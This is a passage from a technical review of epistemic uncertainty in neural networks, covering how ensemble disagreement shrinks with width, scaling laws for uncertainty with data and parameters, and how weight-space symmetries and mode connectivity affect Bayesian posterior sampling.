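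If widening shrinks all scores in proportion, their order stays the same, and lowering the alarm threshold is enough to correct for it. Changing the threshold fails only when the scores of unfamiliar inputs shrink enough, relative to those of familiar ones, to change the order. On MNIST, the scores of unfamiliar inputs rose relative to those of familiar ones. In the hole Fellaji and Pennerath described, the order was reversed.

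Disagreement can also collapse for reasons unrelated to width. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied networks that process graphs, such as molecules or road maps, by passing information between neighbouring nodes (message passing). They found that separately trained copies made nearly the same predictions. On classification tasks, an ensemble of five gave the correct labels less than 1% more likelihood than a single network, compared with about 20% in well-known image benchmarks. Ensembles of ten did no better. The researchers link the collapse to message passing, which smooths out differences between neighbours. Agreement between large networks therefore does not by itself show that they contain hidden ensembles.

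### An exact calculation with random features

Dern and colleagues studied a model simple enough for the effect of width to be calculated. In random-feature regression, the hidden layer keeps its random initial weights $\omega_i$ and training adjusts only the final weights $\theta_i$:

$$h_D(x) = \frac{\theta_1\,\phi(\omega_1,x)+\dots+\theta_D\,\phi(\omega_D,x)}{\sqrt D}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of features, which plays the role of width. With more features than training points ($D > N$), many choices of $\theta$ fit the data exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. Let $\Phi$ be the $N \times D$ table of feature values at the training inputs, $\phi_x$ the row of feature values at a new input $x$, and $\mathbf{y}$ the training labels. The fitted model predicts

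$$h_D(x) = \phi_x\,\Phi^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top)^{-1}\,\mathbf{y}.$$

The kernel $k(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_\omega[\phi(\omega,x)\,\phi(\omega,x')]$ measures the similarity of two inputs by the average product of their features. Let $K$ contain the similarities among the training inputs, and $k_x$ those between $x$ and each training input. As $D$ grows, the products of features approach their averages, and the model approaches $h_\infty(x) = k_x^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y}$, which does not depend on the random draw.

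To find out what an ensemble of narrower models predicts, split the new input's features into a part that the training inputs' features can predict linearly and a remainder:

$$\phi_x = k_x^\top K^{-1}\Phi + r(x)\,u, \qquad r(x)^2 = k(x,x) - k_x^\top K^{-1}k_x.$$

The row $u$ is the remainder, scaled so that its entries have an average square of 1. Substituting this into the prediction gives

$$h_D(x) = h_\infty(x) + r(x)\,u\,\Phi^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top)^{-1}\,\mathbf{y}.$$

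Every member of an ensemble has the same first term and its own random second term. If the remainder averages to zero whatever the features at the training inputs are, the second term disappears from the average of infinitely many members. The infinite ensemble then makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance among the members follows directly:

$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl[h_D(x)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(h_D(x)-h_\infty(x))^2\bigr].$$

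In this model, disagreement between networks measures how far we would expect a prediction to move if the width were unlimited. This matches Abe and colleagues' finding that members of real ensembles disagree mostly where a larger network would do better.

Dern and colleagues state the equality for any well-behaved features whose remainder is uncorrelated with $\Phi$, but that condition is slightly too weak. Suppose there is one training input, with label 1, and each feature's values at that input and a new input are equally likely to be (1, 2) or (2, −1). The products are 2 and −2, so the kernel between the two inputs is zero and the infinitely wide model predicts 0. A model with two features predicts 2 if both are of the first kind, −0.5 if both are of the second, and 0 if they are mixed, so the average prediction is 0.375 instead of 0. The error hardly matters for wide models. With 200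 features in this example, the ensemble average is off by only about 0.002, while single models scatter by about 0.06. In Dern and colleagues' simulations with 200 features, an ensemble of 10,000 models was usually indistinguishable from the infinitely wide one.

When the features are Gaussian, the equality is exact and the variance has a simple formula for $D > N+1$:

$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl[h_D(x)\bigr] = \frac{r(x)^2\,\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2}{D-N-1}, \qquad \lVert h_\infty\rVert^2 = \mathbf{y}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y}.$$

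The norm $\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2$ describes how complicated the fitted function is and is the same for every new input. The quantity $r(x)^2$ is the variance that a Gaussian process with this kernel assigns to its prediction at $x$. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian method that puts a probability distribution directly on functions, and researchers often use it as the standard for judging other uncertainty estimates. Its variance is large far from the training inputs and does not depend on $D$.

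With six training points and $\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2 = 1$, the formula gives the following variances for an input near the data ($r^2 = 0.1$) and one far from it ($r^2 = 0.8$):

| | Factor | Near the data | Far from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, $D = 20$ | 1/13 | 0.0077 | 0.062 |
| Ensemble, $D = 200$ | 1/193 | 0.00052 | 0.0041 |
| Ensemble, $D = 2{,}000$ | 1/1993 | 0.00005 | 0.0004 |
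| Gaussian process | none | 0.1 | 0.8 |

When the number of features grows from 20 to 2,000, the ensemble variance falls by a factor of about 150, although the models have learned nothing new about the distant input. The Gaussian process's uncertainty does not change. At every width, the distant input has eight times the ensemble variance of the near one, so the AUROC stays the same. Multiplying the ensemble variance by $(D-N-1)/\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2$ would recover $r^2$.

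The formula might also explain Fellaji and Pennerath's hole. With 200 features, the factor rises from 1/193 with six training points to 1/99 with a hundred. More data lowers $r^2$ but raises this factor, so disagreement can grow with the training set at first. This is only an analogy, because Fellaji and Pennerath trained every layer of their networks and used them to predict classes.

With realistic features, the ensemble variance may not be a fixed multiple of $r^2$. A ReLU feature, $\max(0, \omega^\top x)$, depends on a few random numbers, and its values at enough training inputs can determine all of them. The remainder at a new input is then not independent of $\Phi$. Dern and colleagues construct two inputs with the same $r^2$ whose ensemble variances differ by a factor of 1.8. With six training points and 200 ReLU features, they found that the ensemble variance and the Gaussian-process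 variance differed substantially in shape across the input range. An ensemble can then rank inputs differently from the Gaussian process.

They conclude that ensemble variance generally matches no conventional notion of uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favourable to ensembles. It divides epistemic uncertainty into a part due to the random choice of training data and a part due to randomness in training, and argues that deep ensembles capture the second, which was the larger part in its experiments. The two views are compatible. The members of an ensemble are all trained on the same data, so their disagreement can only reflect randomness in training. If that randomness fades with width, the uncertainty due to the data remains, but their disagreement does not measure it.

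The equality between ensembles and wide models also requires the hidden layer to stay fixed. Real networks learn their features, and a wide network may learn different features from a narrow one. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) reports that averaging narrow networks does not reproduce the behaviour of an infinitely wide one. Widening such networks also shifts their average prediction, so the variance among ensemble members leaves out part of the change that extra width would bring.

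### What happens at infinite width

Kirsch looks for theoretical support in the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks trained by gradient descent. He says that networks with different random starts converge to the same function in the limit of infinite width, so their disagreement vanishes. He calls the link to his hypothesis speculative, but the claim that the networks converge is itself wrong for the standard version of the theory.

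Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, worked out what such a network predicts after training. The individual weights of a very wide network hardly move, so its output changes almost linearly with them. The tangent kernel $\Theta(x,x')$ measures how much a training step on input $x'$ changes the output at $x$. Let $X$ stand for the training inputs, $\Theta$ without arguments for the kernel among them, and $f_0$ for the network's output before training. With squared error and training to convergence, the final output is

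$$f(x) = \underbrace{\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\mathbf{y}}_{\text{learned from the data}} + \underbrace{f_0(x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}f_0(X)}_{\text{left over from the random start}}.$$

As the width grows, the kernel stops depending on the random weights, so the first part becomes the same for every member. The second part remains random. It is zero at the training inputs, where every member fits the labels, and generally nonzero elsewhere.

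With one training input and $\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1} = 0.5$, suppose one member starts with outputs of 0.8 at the new input and 0.2 at the training input. After training, it still has $0.8 - 0.5\times0.2 = 0.7$ left over from initialization at the new input. A second member that starts with −0.3 and 0.4 has $-0.3 - 0.5\times0.4 = -0.5$ left over. The two members agree exactly on the training data but differ by 1.2 at the new input, however wide they are.

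Lee and colleagues checked the formula with 100 networks that each had three hidden layers of 8,192 units. For inputs between two training images, the mean and variance of the networks' outputs closely followed the theory throughout training.

The remaining spread among infinitely wide networks matches that of samples from a Bayesian posterior if training adjusts only the last layer, but generally doesn't if training adjusts every layer. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) also distinguishes the spread from a posterior, describing it as fluctuation from one random start to another, but says that using it as a measure of confidence is not unreasonable.

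Dern and colleagues get a different limit because their models start with all the trained weights at zero, so the initial output is zero and contributes nothing to the trained models' predictions. The ensemble members differ only because each has its own random features, and hence its own version of the kernel. This difference shrinks as the number of features grows.

Other ways of setting up a network also make the initial output shrink with width. The output is the sum of $n$ hidden units' signals, each multiplied by a random weight. In the standard tangent-kernel set-up, the weights have size $1/\sqrt n$, so the variance of the sum is about $n \times 1/n = 1$ at any width. If the weights have size $1/n$, the variance is about $n \times 1/n^2 = 1/n$. At a width of 10,000, the initial outputs of different networks then differ by only about 0.01.

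The second scaling is part of a set-up called μP, which adjusts learning rates so that even infinitely wide networks learn features. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) proves that in μP the trained output converges to one deterministic function as width grows. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same limit for networks with many layers. The 2023 study of networks across widths found that variance due to random initialization falls inversely with width, and that networks trained for longer must be wider to reach the limiting behaviour.

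Whether disagreement vanishes at infinite width therefore depends on how the initial weights and learning rates scale. Kirsch's claim fails in the set-up he cites but holds in μP, where the randomness averages out over hidden units, which fits his intuition. But this shows only that wide networks end up with the same function, not that each contains a diverse ensemble that one could extract and use.

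His MNIST results look more like the case where some disagreement remains. If disagreement fell in inverse proportion to width, it would have dropped fourfold between 32 and 128 times the base width. Instead, it stayed at 0.11 on clothing and fell only from 0.011 to 0.010 on digits. One dataset and a handful of widths aren't enough to settle the question, and networks trained to classify with dropout don't exactly meet the theory's assumptions.

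Disagreement also falls slowly in language models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) finds that disagreement between ensemble members is proportional to the number of parameters raised to a power between −0.20 and −0.08, so a hundred times as many parameters would reduce it by 31% to 60%. The error that the members share, which disagreement doesn't measure, falls faster.

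## How much epistemic uncertainty remains as data and parameters grow

Ensembles and Bayesian methods are worth the extra computation only if there is epistemic uncertainty left to measure. Rosso and colleagues measured how fast this uncertainty falls, and they conclude that the large amount of data available to developers of large networks is typically not enough to make it negligible. They were responding to sceptics who argue that, with so much data, almost none remains.

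### The classical 1/N rate

In simple models, one can calculate how much uncertainty is left. Suppose $y = \theta^\top\phi(x) + \text{noise}$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of $d$ fixed features, $\theta$ contains the $d$ unknown weights, and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. The prior on the weights is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma_0$. If $\Phi$ is the table of features of the $N$ training examples, the posterior covariance is

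$$\Sigma_N = \left(\frac{\Phi^\top\Phi}{\sigma^2} + \Sigma_0^{-1}\right)^{-1},$$

and the variance of the prediction at a new input is

$$\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\phi(x)^\top\Sigma_N\,\phi(x)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Each example adds its $\phi\phi^\top$ to $\Phi^\top\Phi$, so for large $N$ the sum is close to $N C$, where $C$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the inputs. The prior term stays fixed, so it becomes negligible as $N$ grows. The epistemic variance is then about $\sigma^2\,\phi(x)^\top C^{-1}\phi(x)/N$, so doubling the data halves it. With a single weight, inputs of ±1, and noise and prior variances of 1, the epistemic variance is exactly $1/(N+1)$, which is 0.1 after 9 examples and 0.01 after 99.

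The epistemic part is about $\phi(x)^\top C^{-1}\phi(x)/(2N)$ nats, which averages $d/(2N)$ over inputs like the training ones. The model's excess loss, which is its log loss minus that of the true distribution, also averages about $d/(2N)$. With 10 weights and 1,000 examples, both averages are about 0.005 nats. So in this model, the epistemic uncertainty that the method reports matches, on average, the error that limited data causes.

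How well the posterior's spread matches the model's error depends on whether the model can represent the true function. Suppose we fit straight lines to points from the parabola $y=x^2$, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best line is flat at a height of 1/3. After a million examples, the posterior is concentrated on lines very close to this one, so their predictions at $x=0$ are almost identical, and all are wrong by about 1/3.

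### When many weight settings give the same function

The classical result also requires the model to be identifiable, which means that different weights give different functions. Neural networks don't meet this requirement. In the network $y = a\,b\,x + \text{noise}$, for example, the data can determine the product $ab$ but not $a$ and $b$ separately. If the true product is 1, the posterior stays spread along the curve $ab=1$ however many examples arrive, so the weights remain uncertain even as the uncertainty about the function disappears.

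Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers such models. It replaces the number of weights with the learning coefficient $\lambda$, which describes how rare good weight settings are. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of the settings whose expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $V(\varepsilon)$ falls roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, so a small $\lambda$ means good settings remain relatively common even under a strict standard.

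In an identifiable model, the loss rises quadratically around a single best setting. The good settings fill a region whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in each of $d$ directions, which gives $\lambda = d/2$. In the tiny network, they form a strip along a curve, and only the strip's width shrinks as $\varepsilon$ decreases, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 rather than the 1 that two weights would normally give. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) argues that the learning coefficient $\lambda$, which reflects this difference, is the correct way to count a network's effective parameters.

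The expected excess loss of the Bayesian model average, in the form that *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) gives, is

$$\frac{\lambda}{N} - \frac{m-1}{N\ln N} + \text{smaller terms}.$$

The integer $m$ is 1 in identifiable models. In other models, it corrects for a logarithmic factor that $V(\varepsilon)$ can have. With 1,000 examples, the tiny network's expected excess loss is about 0.0005 nats, half of what we would expect from its number of weights. So extra parameters don't necessarily add much uncertainty about the function. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) adds that the error also depends on the training distribution, so the same network can have a different $\lambda$ on different data.

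The theory describes a fixed model as the data grow without limit, and a large network may be far from that limit. The theory also can't explain why different methods give different rates for the same network, because $\lambda/N$ falls at the same rate in every such model. Rosso and colleagues prove a link between excess loss and reported uncertainty only for linear models, and say that the role of $\lambda$ in overparameterised networks is still poorly understood.

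### Power laws in image classifiers

Their experiments test whether epistemic uncertainty in real networks follows a power law, $N^{\gamma}$, where a negative $\gamma$ means uncertainty falls with more data. They trained ResNets, WideResNets and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of ImageNet with 32-pixel images. They estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles of five or ten networks, and posterior sampling restricted to the first one or two layers. For each training-set size, they averaged the entropy-based scores over a fixed test set. They fitted a straight line to the results on logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line with slope $\gamma$.

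| Networks | Method | What increased | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets and WideResNets | Dropout | Data | Fell |
| ResNets and WideResNets | Deep ensembles | Data | Fell fastest |
| ResNets | Dropout with flat-region training | Data | Rose |
| Phi-2 language model | Low-rank posterior | Fine-tuning data | Flat |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 | IVON | Parameters | Rose |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 | Dropout | Parameters | Did not rise |
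| Vision transformers | Dropout | Parameters | Fell |

In a poster on the same work, Rosso and colleagues report that epistemic uncertainty fell more slowly than aleatoric uncertainty on CIFAR-100. This supports their answer to the sceptics, although the fall in the aleatoric estimate resembles the artefact that Wimmer and colleagues found. The aleatoric estimate stayed level on ImageNet, as it should.

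The power laws also held on corrupted images. The researchers trained networks on growing subsets of clean CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on images with many types of corruption at five severities. They expected epistemic uncertainty to be larger on these images and to decline gradually as training examples filled in the space around them. But adding clean photographs doesn't give a network examples of blur or noise, so the decline is justified only if errors on the corrupted images fall too.

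A developer can use a fitted exponent γ to predict how much data a given reduction in uncertainty needs. Halving the uncertainty takes $2^{1/|\gamma|}$ times as much data. Rosso and colleagues report an exponent close to −1 for the linearised Laplace approximation, a method that replaces the network with a linear model around its trained weights. With that exponent, a developer with 50,000 examples would need about 100,000 to halve the uncertainty. If the exponent were −0.2, the developer would need 1.6 million.

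The −1 rate is weak evidence about neural networks in general because the test used a network with 50 hidden units, a two-dimensional toy problem and at most 500 examples. More importantly, linearising the network turns it into the classical model, which should have the classical rate once the data outweigh the prior.

Most of the other fits cover too narrow a range for long extrapolations. Many use only four training sets, containing 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data. Suppose the uncertainty is $0.02 + 1000/N$, so that it levels off at 0.02. It is then 0.100, 0.060, 0.047 and 0.040 at 12,500, 25,000, 37,500 and 50,000 examples. A power law with an exponent of −0.67 fits all four values to within about 3%. But at five million examples it predicts 0.0018, while the true value is 0.0202, about eleven times as high.

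Some of the ImageNet tests used nine training-set sizes, which makes those fits more convincing. But for a vision transformer trained on 250,000 to 1.2 million images, the researchers showed a second fit without the smallest training set, to show more clearly how uncertainty fell at larger sizes. Leaving out a point would not change the fit if the relationship were an exact power law.

The measured uncertainty can also fall because predictions become more confident. With two labels, if a network gives one label a probability $\pi$, its epistemic uncertainty in nats is approximately

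$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{Var}(f),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ is the variance of the logit across weight settings. If $\pi$ moves from 0.5 to 0.99 while the logits vary as much as before, the score falls 25-fold. That fall is appropriate if the network has good reason to be confident. In an overconfident network, the same error that inflates its confidence also hides its epistemic uncertainty.

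### Trends that come from the method

The results for model size conflict. Epistemic uncertainty on CIFAR-10 rose from ResNet-18 (11.7 million parameters) to ResNet-152 (60.2 million) under IVON, an optimiser that learns a Gaussian approximation to the posterior during training, but not under dropout. In vision transformers, it fell as the networks grew.

Rosso and colleagues expected epistemic uncertainty to increase with the number of parameters, and suggest that dropout didn't detect the increase because it is a limited approximation. They also suggest that extra parameters mostly add redundant weight settings that compute the same functions, which would explain a flat trend. For the transformers, they propose that larger models learn smoother features, so switching off random units changes the predictions less. Each explanation is plausible, but they proposed them after seeing the results,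 and together the explanations could account for almost any trend. An earlier version of the study reported no clear relationship between epistemic uncertainty and the number of parameters.

In a toy network, the method alone can determine whether estimated uncertainty rises or falls as the network grows. Let the output be the sum of $n$ units, each with a signal of 1 and a weight of $1/n$, so the output is 1 at any size. Dropout removes each unit with probability 0.5 and doubles the remaining ones, which gives the output a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$. A Gaussian approximation might instead add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight, which gives the output a standard deviation of $0.01\sqrt n$.

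With 100 units, both methods give an uncertainty of 0.1. With 400 units, the dropout estimate falls to 0.05 and the Gaussian estimate rises to 0.2, although the network computes the same function and has seen no new data. In practice, a Gaussian method adjusts the noise on each weight to the data, but this adjustment is not guaranteed to depend on network size in the right way.

The settings can matter as much as the choice of method. For the IVON experiment, the researchers list an effective sample size of 1,281,167, the number of training images in ImageNet, although CIFAR-10 has only 50,000. IVON's variance for each weight is inversely proportional to this setting. If the list is accurate, the variances were roughly 26 times smaller than they would have been with the correct sample size. Correcting the setting would change the level of uncertainty, though the upward trend may remain.

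Changing the training method can even reverse the effect of adding data. Sharpness-aware minimisation favours regions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. When the researchers combined it with dropout, epistemic uncertainty in ResNets rose as the training set grew. They hypothesise that these flat regions contain a wider variety of functions. Whatever the cause, the increase does not reflect a loss of knowledge about photographs.

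In the language-model test, the researchers fine-tuned Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, on pairs of questions from the website Quora and on school science questions. They approximated the posterior only over a small set of weights added for fine-tuning. Epistemic uncertainty stayed flat regardless of how much of the fine-tuning data they used. They attribute this to Phi-2's pretraining, which used so much text that a comparatively small dataset could hardly change the model's uncertainty.

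The prior could produce the same flat line. For a single weight, the posterior variance is $1/(\rho + Nj)$, where $\rho$ is the prior's precision (one divided by its variance), $N$ is the number of examples, and $j$ is the information each example adds. If $\rho=1$ and $j$ is one millionth, increasing the data from 25,000 to 100,000 examples lowers the variance by only 7%. The line would then be flat because the fine-tuning data added little information about those weights, rather than because the model had already learned the answers. Testing other priors, as the researchers did in their toy problem, would help to distinguish these explanations.

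### The spread of performance across networks

Physicists often need to know how much a result depends on a network's random initialisation. In *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn (2025) trained 150 small networks at each of several training-set sizes. The tasks were recognising handwritten digits, classifying CIFAR images, and inferring a particle's energy from a simulated detector. Both the mean test loss and its standard deviation across networks followed power laws in the amount of training data.

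The ratio of the loss's standard deviation to its mean became roughly constant once there was enough data. If the mean loss is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and more data lowers the mean to 0.02, the standard deviation should fall to about 0.002. A laboratory could then measure the ratio with many runs on a small dataset, which take little compute, and use it to predict the spread on a large one. The calculated ratio for infinitely wide networks had the same order of magnitude as the measured one, although the hidden layers in the experiment had only 30 units.

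Networks can have a small spread in loss and still disagree on individual inputs. Two classifiers that are each wrong on a different tenth of the images have the same error rate but disagree on a fifth of them. The result is useful for estimating how much a network's overall performance would vary if it were retrained, but much less useful for deciding whether to trust a particular prediction.

### Whether a predictable uncertainty is correct

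An uncertainty score can follow a smooth power law and still be wrong. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that the scaling laws of Rosso and colleagues describe only the part of epistemic uncertainty that appears as disagreement between plausible models. The rest is error that all those models share, like the error of straight lines fitted to a parabola.

They give the example of a language model that ignores the preceding text and always predicts each word's overall frequency. Such a model can be perfectly calibrated, and an ensemble of them would agree completely, even though all the information in the preceding text is missing. For an ensemble of language models, they divide the error as follows:

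$$\underbrace{\bar L - E}_{\text{members' excess loss}} = \underbrace{\bar L - L_{\text{ens}}}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{ens}} - E}_{\text{invisible}}.$$

Here $\bar L$ is the members' average loss, $L_{\text{ens}}$ is the loss of their combined prediction, and $E$ is the loss of a model that predicted the true probability of every next token.

In one model family trained on web text, the fitted exponents for model size were −0.162 for the visible part of the excess loss, which ensemble disagreement reveals, and −0.240 for the invisible part, which it misses. With a hundred times as many parameters, the visible part would fall to 47% of its former size and the invisible part to 33%. Ensemble members would therefore disagree less, but their disagreement would reveal a larger share of their excess loss. If it revealed 20% for the smaller models, it would reveal about 26% for the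 larger ones.

Adding data had a different effect in small models that predict text one character at a time, where disagreement changed little once the training set exceeded 25 bytes per parameter. This contrasts with the steady declines in image classifiers, and is another reason not to assume that an exponent measured in one setting holds in another.

All of this is hard to check because nobody knows $E$ for human text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a range of 0.260 to 0.334 nats per byte, and for some values in that range the visible share can grow only slightly. As a second check, they treated a stronger model's probabilities as the truth. For smaller Qwen models, for example, they used the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The visible share again increased overall with size in all five families they tested. Among the larger public models, disagreement was also better than entropy at identifying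 the contexts where a model was furthest from the reference. But a reference model trained on similar text may share the smaller models' mistakes, and the method would count those mistakes as knowledge.

Particle physics offers problems where the truth is available. Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, trained networks to imitate slow calculations of how likely a particle interaction is. The calculated values contain almost no noise, so more data, more computation or a better network could remove nearly all of the error. Each network gives a prediction $\hat A(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, and learns both by minimising

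$$\frac{(A(x)-\hat A(x))^2}{2\sigma(x)^2} + \ln\sigma(x),$$

where $A(x)$ is the true value. Raising $\sigma$ reduces the penalty for a large error, but the logarithm makes it costly to do so everywhere.

The learned uncertainties generally fell as data or computation increased. To check them, the researchers divided each error by its predicted $\sigma$. If the uncertainties are right, these ratios should follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so about 68% of them should lie between −1 and 1. Most of the distribution matched this closely, though the uncertainty was slightly overestimated in the tails, and the match improved with more data.

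For the largest network, the mean squared error was proportional to $N^{-1.93}$, so the typical error was proportional to about $N^{-0.96}$. If the learned uncertainty, expressed as a standard deviation, follows the typical error, halving it takes about 2.05 times as much data. In the classical model, halving the standard deviation takes four times as much data, and halving the variance takes twice as much.

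Most problems are unlikely to be this favourable. Bahl and colleagues attribute the exponents to the number of variables, $k$, needed to describe an input. Spreading $N$ examples over $k$ dimensions leaves gaps of about $N^{-1/k}$. If the network fits a linear piece around each example, its error grows with the square of the gap, so the squared error is at most proportional to $N^{-4/k}$. Their interaction has five variables, which gives a minimum exponent of 0.8, and the network's exponent was much higher. For a problem with 40 variables, the minimum is only 0.1, and halving the squared error could take about a thousand times as much data.

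Even this test doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty due to limited data, which Bahl and colleagues did not estimate separately. They treat $\sigma$ as covering noise and the network's limited flexibility. Researchers could check the uncertainty due to limited data by generating labels from known probabilities, training networks on datasets of increasing size, and comparing the reported epistemic uncertainty with the actual excess loss on each input. In the linear model, both quantities fall as $d/(2N)$ on average. In a large network, matching rates of decline would not show that the reported uncertainty is accurate, because it could be a hundred times too small at every dataset size.

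## What extra parameters do to the shape of the posterior

A sampler moves through weight space and should visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The pessimistic argument is that every extra weight makes this harder, because it adds a dimension to search and often another direction that the data do not constrain. The posteriors of larger networks also have far more separate peaks, and a sampler that moves in small steps may never cross the low-probability region between two of them.

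Each part of this argument is true, but we can conclude little from it about predictions without knowing which peaks correspond to different functions and whether the peaks are really separate.

### Copies of the same function

Consider a network with one hidden layer of $M$ tanh units. Swapping two units, along with all their weights, leaves the output unchanged, so the same units can appear in $M!$ orders. Because $\tanh(-a) = -\tanh(a)$, flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of one unit also changes nothing, which gives two options per unit. A typical weight setting therefore belongs to a family of

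$$M! \times 2^M$$

settings that compute the same function. For $M = 10$ this is $3{,}628{,}800 \times 1{,}024$, or about 3.7 billion. An eleventh unit multiplies the number by 22.

With more hidden layers, the counts for each layer multiply. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) gives $(n!)^{d-1}$ for reorderings alone, in a network with $d-1$ hidden layers of $n$ units each. With sign flips included, a network with two hidden layers of 64 tanh units has about $5 \times 10^{216}$ equivalent copies of each weight setting, too many for any sampler to visit.

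Fortunately, it doesn't need to. A Gaussian prior with the same variance for every weight gives all the copies equal probability. The posterior then divides into $K$ regions that are mirror images of each other, and each gives the same average prediction. If $R_1$ is one of them,

$$\int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\,dw = K\int_{R_1} p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\,dw.$$

A sampler that explores one region thoroughly therefore gets the right Bayesian model average.

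Separate peaks do matter when they represent different functions. Suppose 60% of the posterior probability lies around functions that give a photograph a 0.9 chance of showing a cat, and 40% lies around functions that give it 0.1. The correct average is 0.58. A sampler stuck at the larger peak gives 0.9, and its samples show no disagreement. Running one chain (a sequence of samples from one starting point) at each peak and pooling them equally gives 0.5, which is closer but still wrong, because neither chain measures how much probability its peak holds. All of these numbers would be the same if each peak had 3.7 billion copies.

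The copies cause trouble for methods that summarise the posterior by its average weights. Averaging a tanh network with the copy that has every sign flipped sets all the weights to zero, which gives a network whose output doesn't depend on its input.

### Paths between the peaks

The peaks may also be less isolated than they look, because curved, low-loss paths usually connect separately trained networks, a property called mode connectivity. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018) found it in a wide range of modern architectures. The loss is high along the straight line between two solutions but stays almost constant along a path with a single well-placed bend.

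Extra units help to create such paths. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) consider the smallest network that fits the data perfectly, and assume that its best parameter settings are isolated points that differ only in the order of the units. They prove that adding one unit to each layer joins all of these points into a single connected set.

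Two units, A and B, can swap places without changing the network's function at any point if the network has a spare unit. The spare starts with an outgoing weight of zero, so changing its incoming weights doesn't affect the output. Once those weights match A's, both units produce the same signal, and we can gradually transfer A's outgoing weight to the spare without changing the output. A's outgoing weight is then zero, so A can take over B's role in the same way, and B can then take over A's old role from the spare.

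A path between peaks can still be too narrow for a sampler to find. *Connecting the Dots* (Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues, 2024) points out that peaks are effectively disconnected if the sampler never crosses between them, even if they are connected in theory. Running several chains and comparing them gives more direct evidence.

The standard comparison is a statistic called $\hat R$. Let $W$ be the average variance within a chain and $B$ the variance of the chains' means. Then

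$$\hat R = \frac{W + B}{W}.$$

If two chains each have a variance of 1 and their means are 0 and 0.6, $B$ is 0.09 and $\hat R$ is 1.09. An $\hat R$ near 1 means one chain covers about the same range as all the chains together.

Izmailov and colleagues computed $\hat R$ for their HMC chains on CIFAR-10 and on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative. About 91% of the predictive probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB had an $\hat R$ below 1.1. Most weights also had a low $\hat R$, but some had a very large one, so the chains were sampling different distributions in weight space. Symmetric copies could produce this pattern, because chains in different copies have different weights but make the same predictions.

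Izmailov and colleagues also plotted the posterior density on a plane through three samples from a single HMC chain. The samples appeared to lie on three isolated peaks. HMC is extremely unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, so a route outside the plane probably connects the three. The researchers describe this as a stronger form of mode connectivity, because a sampler can follow the paths.

Chains can agree even when all of them have missed the same region, and about 9% of the CIFAR-10 probabilities did not meet the threshold. The study also used only one architecture for each type of data, so it does not show whether connectivity improves with size.

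Sommer and colleagues varied the size of small fully connected networks on regression problems such as predicting the strength of concrete. In a seven-layer network, different sampling chains settled on separate peaks for the first layer's weights. The chains moved much more and overlapped in the middle layers, then became concentrated again in the last layer. They conjecture that the input ties first-layer units to particular roles, while units in the middle can exchange roles freely. If so, a sampler might need to cover only the few distinct peaks of the early layers, however many peaks the whole network's posterior has.

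In practice, however, their samplers failed more often in larger networks. They counted a chain as passing if it predicted better than a linear model, a very low bar. With eight tanh units, every chain passed on all four datasets. On two of those datasets, only 53% to 56% of chains passed with 64 units, and 31% to 39% passed with three layers of 32 units. When the three-layer networks used ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, no chain passed on either dataset.

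The failed chains had barely moved from where they started. ReLU chains started from trained networks did not fail this way, so the difficulty seems to be reaching a good region rather than moving around once there. The prior may have contributed, because it gave weights the same variance at every width, which lets signals grow very large in wide ReLU networks.

Sommer and colleagues also criticise $\hat R$. Suppose the variance between chain means is 1 in both the first layer and a middle layer, but the variance within each chain is 0.1 in the first layer and 10 in the middle one. $\hat R$ is then 11 in the first layer and 1.1 in the middle one, so averaging it over all the weights can hide the first layer's failure to mix.

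They also argue that a test should not penalise chains for computing different functions, since visiting different peaks is useful. This makes sense for someone who only wants good predictions. But if chains stay at different peaks, pooling them equally can give the wrong average, as in the cat photograph example.

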